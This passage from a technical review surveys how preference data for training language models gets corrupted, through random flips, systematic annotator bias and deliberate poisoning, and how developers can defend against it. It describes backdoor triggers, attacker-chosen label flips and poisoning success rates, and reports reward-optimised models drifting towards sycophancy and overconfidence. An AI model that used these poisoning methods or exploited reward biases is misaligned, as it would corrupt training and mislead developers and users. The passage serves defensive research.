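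| Lai and colleagues | Supervised examples | Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Share of new prompts on which the model consults the attacker's source | 13–30% after clean training |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% of DPO pairs | Pythia 2.8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Share of new prompts that get a negative view of AI | 30% and 7% |

Studies report the amount of poison as a percentage of different totals. The 2% of refusal examples that Sanderson and colleagues poisoned is less than 0.4% of their whole fine-tuning set, and a percentage of pretraining tokens can amount to hundreds of thousands of documents. Some rates were measured straight after poisoning and others after several stages of clean training. The target behaviours also differ in difficulty, from producing gibberish to running a particular command.

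The number of attempts alone can reverse a comparison. With a rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts, the average rate per attempt could be as low as about 8%. Conversely, if Qwen2.5 7B had a 7% chance of speaking negatively of AI on every attempt at every prompt, it would do so at least once in 32 attempts on about 90% of prompts.

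## Correcting biased labels and withstanding poisoned ones

Every remedy for bad preference labels assumes something about how they went wrong. Noise-corrected losses are designed for random errors. Methods for systematic bias require the developer to name the feature annotators overvalue. Defences against poisoning have to allow for an attacker who chooses which records to corrupt. A remedy designed for one kind of error may do nothing about another, or make it worse.

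### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose each label has flipped with probability ε, whatever the responses say. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this by changing the loss. If ℓ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and ℓ′ is the loss for the reversed one, the corrected loss is

$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

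To see why this works, let *L* be the loss under the correct label and *L*′ the loss under the wrong one. The record is correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the numerator averages

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L' - \varepsilon L\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,L$$

The terms in *L*′ cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the clean loss. If a share *q* of the recorded labels favours response A, the corrected loss is smallest when the model predicts a preference for A of (*q* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier example, a 10% flip rate turned a 70% preference into 66%. The correction restores the 70%, since (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70.

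The correction makes estimates less precise. For a simplified policy, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Matching the precision of clean data therefore takes 25 times as many comparisons at a 40% flip rate. The subtracted term also makes the loss on a pair keep falling without limit as the score gap grows, even once the model ranks the pair as its label does, so a flexible model can exaggerate its preferences.

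### Why the correction fails on systematic errors

In the Great Wall example, annotators who found corrections rude changed 7% of all labels. On a quarter of prompts, they chose the correction 42% of the time instead of 70%. A developer who sets ε to 0.07 adjusts that 42% to (0.42 − 0.07)/0.86, or about 41%, which is slightly further from the true 70%. On the other prompts, where the labels are sound, a 70% preference becomes 73%. The correction pushes every preference away from 50%, so it cannot reverse a wrong ranking.

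A formula that matched the real error would recover the true figure. Annotators switched 40% of the choices that should have gone to the correcting answer and none of the others, so dividing 0.42 by 0.6 gives 0.70. But to write that formula, the developer must already know which prompts are affected, in which direction and by how much.

### Losses for an uncertain flip rate

A developer rarely knows the flip rate exactly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that they say tolerates overestimates. For a score gap Δ between the chosen and rejected responses, it is

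$$-\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), the probability of the recorded label after random flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss and rejected it because its average does not equal the clean loss. With many labels per pair, this loss and their older one lead to the same prediction. But when the model assigns a label a very low probability, this loss gives that label almost no weight, while the older one gives it the most.

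Wang and colleagues tested both on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They reversed up to 40% of the labels at random and had GPT-5 compare the trained model's answers with those of its starting model. These are the win rates for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
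|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| IPO (a squared loss) | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Corrected loss from 2024 | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| New loss | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Both corrected losses hold up much better than ordinary DPO as the share of flipped labels rises, and the new one is only slightly better than the old. On TL;DR, most of the advantage was present before the researchers flipped any labels, when IPO, which does not adjust for a flip rate, did just as well. Some of the gain may come from correcting errors already in the data, but some probably comes from fitting the labels less aggressively.

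The proof that overestimating the flip rate does no harm assumes that one response in each pair is always truly better. Real preferences are often split, and overestimating the flip rate to be safe can then erase real disagreement. If 70% of people prefer A and no labels were flipped, assuming a 20% flip rate gives a predicted preference of 83% for A, and assuming 30% gives 100%.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to flip rates that vary between examples, but every rate must stay below one half. If the correcting answer is always the better one, 58% of the labels on the Great Wall prompts are wrong, so the guarantee doesn't cover those prompts. The researchers' experiments added only random flips, not errors that depend on content.

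### When suppressing one bias feeds another

If a developer knows which feature annotators overvalue, they can reduce the reward for it, as retraining on rewritten pairs and the agreement penalty both do. Lamparth and colleagues warn that optimisation may then exploit a related feature instead, a problem they call reward bias substitution.

Their length penalty is an example. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and deducted reward for every token. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. They attribute this to the penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models already scoring confident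 answers higher. Shorter answers may also give the model less room to work out what is true, so the shift towards confidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

The usual checks would miss this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has been removed or moved elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome also depends on which responses the starting model produces, as the covariance condition implies.

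They found a similar gap when they re-examined a published correction for length. With all prompts taken together, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction. The second result matters more in practice because best-of-N selects among answers to one prompt.

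The team surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained policy's quality but did not track a stated set of other features that might have shifted. The team recommends applying best-of-N or a short training run to at least two starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This can rule out one bias replacing another only among the features measured.

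### Modelling each annotator's bias

Instead of penalising a feature, Ferrara and colleagues estimate how much annotators like it and allow for that when learning from their choices. The developer declares a feature, and δ is 1 for responses that have it and 0 for the rest. If *u* is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss and θ_k is annotator *k*'s liking for the feature, the new loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \theta_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

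where *w* and *l* mark the chosen and rejected responses. When an annotator who likes long answers chooses the longer one, the loss attributes part of that choice to taste, and the policy learns less from it. When the same annotator chooses the shorter answer, the policy learns more.

In the experiment with signed answers, this correction removed 81–95% of the shift towards favoured names that ordinary DPO had caused. With real annotators, it removed about half of the length that DPO had added. An existing length correction removed 77–89% of the added length, but the policy then leaned towards shorter answers. At that method's published strength, answers fell to 138 tokens and formatting became more common, which is another case of substitution.

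A single θ shared by all annotators worked as well as one θ per annotator, so the method can be used without knowing who gave each label. The per-annotator estimates correlated at 0.95 or higher with the biases planted in the simulated annotators, so they might also help a developer spot unusual annotators in a real pool.

As their proof about votes implies, the method cannot determine how much of a shared preference is bias, because votes show how annotators' biases differ but not their average level. If agreeable answers win 60% of comparisons, counting that lead as quality instead of bias makes the trained policy's odds of agreeing about 58 times higher at a β of 0.1.

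Someone therefore has to choose how common the feature should be. By default, the method keeps it as common as it was in the starting model, which preserves any bias already there, but the developer can set a target rate instead. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "normative" and suggest that judgements from annotators known to be unbiased could settle it, though someone must first decide which annotators those are. Features that nobody declares stay in the policy. When the team declared only one of the two name biases, the other remained, and even the declared one was only partly removed.

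### Filtering out suspicious pairs

An attacker won't tell the developer which feature to declare, so filters look for harmful records instead. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how each training pair affects the reward model's loss on a small, trusted validation set:

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

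Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on pair *i*, ∇*L*_val is the gradient on the validation set, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the validation set. The calculation normally takes too much computation for a language model, so the researchers approximated *H* and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

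They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment and 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers in another. Their filter found the altered labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did. It also flagged pairs in the original data. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 such pairs to be mislabelled, so dropping all 100 would have discarded about as many sound labels as bad ones.

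The filter's findings depend on the validation set. Min and colleagues needed 2,629 concise, helpful answers to detect the length bias and a separate set of 171 objective answers to detect sycophancy, so the developer still has to know what to look for. A backdoor is harder to catch because a clean validation set does not contain the trigger. In the simple reward model used earlier to explain triggers, the poisoned pairs affect the reward only when the trigger is present, so their influence on clean validation data is exactly zero.

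In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder to break the reward model's internal activity into features, and used GPT-4o to help identify 32 related to safety. They scored each pair by how much more strongly the chosen response showed safe features than the rejected one did. Removing a small number of the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward model's safety scores.

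The same scores can help an attacker. When Shi and colleagues used them to choose which labels to reverse, a few reversals sharply reduced safety but hardly affected ordinary chat. The filter also relies on a reward model trained on the data being checked, so poisoned data could distort the features the filter uses.

### A defence that attackers may know about

An attacker who knows how a filter works can choose records that will pass it, as the vote-rigging simulations showed. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) avoid this problem in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* by not trying to identify the attacked pairs.

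Their defence builds on their earlier result that reversing a label shifts the gradient of a simplified DPO policy by a fixed amount, larger for responses that differ more. The size of that shift, *s*, is the same whichever label the dataset records, so the developer can calculate it without knowing what the attacker did. If the attacker can reverse at most *K* of *N* labels, the developer removes the *K* pairs with the largest *s*. With the pairs ranked from largest to smallest, the gradient then differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

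$$\frac{K s_{K+1} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j}{N} + \frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction limits the harm from discarding data, and the second limits the harm from reversed labels that remain. The bound holds for every set of *K* reversals, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defence.

However, the bound doesn't show that removing the pairs is worthwhile. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, the attacker can reverse 100, and *s* is 0.2 for the top 100 and 0.05 for the rest. Without a defence, the attack can shift the gradient by up to 0.002. Trimming reduces that to about 0.0005, but losing the data may shift the gradient by up to another 0.0025. The bound is never lower than the worst case for ordinary DPO. Trimming helps only if the remaining pairs have much the same effect on training as the discarded ones, so that losing data shifts the gradient by much less than the maximum.

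Yang and colleagues tested trimming on three public datasets and found that it helped most when the reversed labels were concentrated among the high-impact pairs. A gentler version gives those pairs less weight instead of removing them, which preserves more of the clean data. Both versions need an upper limit on the number of reversed labels, and neither covers attackers who add pairs or edit prompts. Most of the analysis concerns simplified policies, and the experiments on small neural networks are only preliminary.

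### Limiting what one contributor can do

Another approach is to limit how much any one person can change the result. Averaging several reward models helps when their errors are independent. In the earlier example with a thousand kinds of unseen response, averaging four models would cut the highest overestimate from about 3.2 to 1.6. Averaging does not help when all the models learn the same fault from the same pairs, as happened when Hahm and colleagues tested a version of this idea.

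A developer could instead split contributors into five groups, train a reward model on each group's data, and use the median score. An attacker working through one contributor would then corrupt only one model. In principle this would also weaken a backdoor, because the other four models' training data would not contain the trigger. But each model would have only a fifth of the data, and an attacker with accounts in three groups could still control the median.

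Annotators may also misreport their preferences to get more of what they want. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how this can benefit an annotator. In a version of their example, one annotator values only warmth and another only precision. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of warmth and no precision. A has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike precision as much as they like warmth, the two reports cancel on precision and B wins. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

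With some existing methods, one dishonest annotator can in the worst case remove almost all of the group's benefit. Full protection can also greatly reduce the benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, a group of *k* annotators may get only 1/*k* of the best achievable benefit. This limit comes from a classic theorem that a voting rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting must either always follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

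Their compromise is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median weight on each feature. If three annotators give a feature weights of 0, 0.2 and 1, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0.2. If the third annotator instead claims a weight of 10, the average rises to 3.4 but the median is still 0.2. The method then picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data.

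An annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks as they judge more pairs. It shrinks more slowly if those pairs cover few of the behaviours a policy could show, because the annotator's preferences are then harder to estimate. The proof assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for text, where warmth and length tend to go together. These results are theoretical and don't come from training a language model.

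The median also sacrifices some quality because, like a majority vote, it ignores how strongly a minority feels. Payments for honest reports are an alternative. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) argues that without such payments, groups will usually gain by misreporting when training maximises their combined benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

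### Records of where data came from

Defences that limit each contributor depend on knowing who supplied each preference pair. Once one bad pair turns up, a record of origin lets the developer find and remove everything else from the same source, though it cannot detect poison by itself. Keeping this record doesn't reduce model quality, but it does reduce privacy, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotator identifiers and estimates of individual bias as personal data.

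Such records don't expose one person using many accounts. They also don't protect against training software that changes labels after the developer has checked them, unless the developer compares what the software reads with the original file.

Training without outside labels avoids the problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards gives an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. Such rewards work for mathematics and code but not for qualities such as tact, and training with them may not remove a backdoor planted at an earlier stage.

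### Replacing annotators with AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, and a developer can rerun them when the instructions change. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that even very small judges can be useful. They trained models with as few as 125 million parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels, then had them label the rest. They weighted each new pair by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to its choice, so a 55% preference had a weight of 0.1 and a 95% preference had a weight of 0.9.

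Larger models trained this way outscored models trained on human labels, even when the judge was trained on only 20% of the labels. This is probably because the small judge learns what annotators have in common and averages out their random errors. Averaging would not remove a bias the annotators share, and the weights may strengthen that bias if the judge is most confident where the biased feature is most obvious. A reward model scored the final answers in each comparison, so the study does not show that people would prefer the answers from models trained this way.

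Disagreement between models and people is also hard to interpret. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a public reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF contradicted 26% of the dataset's human labels. They compared its scores with those of an earlier version that had not been trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human annotators in 86% of the pairs where both versions did, but in only 34% of the pairs where both versions contradicted them.

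The human labels may be wrong in many of those cases, or the models may be making the same mistake. HH-RLHF's two sets of instructions could also explain some of the conflict. Agreement between two models is therefore a weak reason to overrule a person's label. Revel and colleagues also found that rewriting responses in a more positive tone tended to worsen the reward model's disagreement with people.

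### Replacing annotators with written principles

Written principles should help if judges go wrong because nobody has told them what to value. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Constitutions to Control* by turning Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, into 329 criteria. Three open models ranked responses using the constitution as a guide and scored each response on the criteria. The researchers then calculated how much weight each criterion needed to reproduce each model's rankings.

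The weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B, so the fitted reward favoured behaviour that the principles discourage. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each weight measures the effect of sycophancy after controlling for the other criteria, so overlap with a criterion such as gentle feedback could have distorted Gemma's result. Still, giving a judge written principles did not reliably produce a reward that followed them.

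An advantage of this approach is that the researchers could see the fault and correct it by changing one number, the penalty on sycophancy. To test this, they asked models to rate the same text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. Increasing the penalty substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including on kinds of text absent from training. Some difference remained, partly because the judges made mistakes when scoring sycophancy.

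The criteria can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and extended it to film recommendations, while those trained with the criteria changed little. The relevant criterion measured whether the model treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so the reward could not directly reflect the stereotype.

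This protection depends on the list of criteria. As Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, a behaviour missing from the list stays outside the developer's control, and optimisation may shift towards it. They also trained models on the best of a fixed set of responses rather than with reinforcement learning, which would put more pressure on any weakness in the criteria.

### What helps with missing coverage

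Most of these methods do not improve coverage. A corrected loss still applies only to recorded pairs, and modelling annotators' tastes provides no information about responses they never compared. Filtering can make gaps worse. Yang and colleagues trim the pairs whose two responses differ most, but a reward model needs such contrasts to generalise. Weighting pairs by an AI judge's confidence may likewise reduce the influence of unfamiliar cases.

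Pessimistic estimates limit the damage from gaps in the data but do not fill them. They give a low value to behaviour that the data barely cover, so the policy tends to avoid it even when it would have been good. AI judges can help fill the gaps by labelling new pairs cheaply, but the developer must first obtain prompts about the missing subject and responses that differ in the relevant way. The judge must also understand the subject, which is uncertain for languages and values that are underrepresented in existing data.

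Written criteria can apply to a response unlike any in the dataset. But estimating their weights from preferences still requires data that covers the behaviour they describe. Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of their 329 criteria, because many described behaviour that rarely or never appeared in their experiments. To use the other 240, a developer would need to collect comparisons that involve those behaviours or set the weights by hand.
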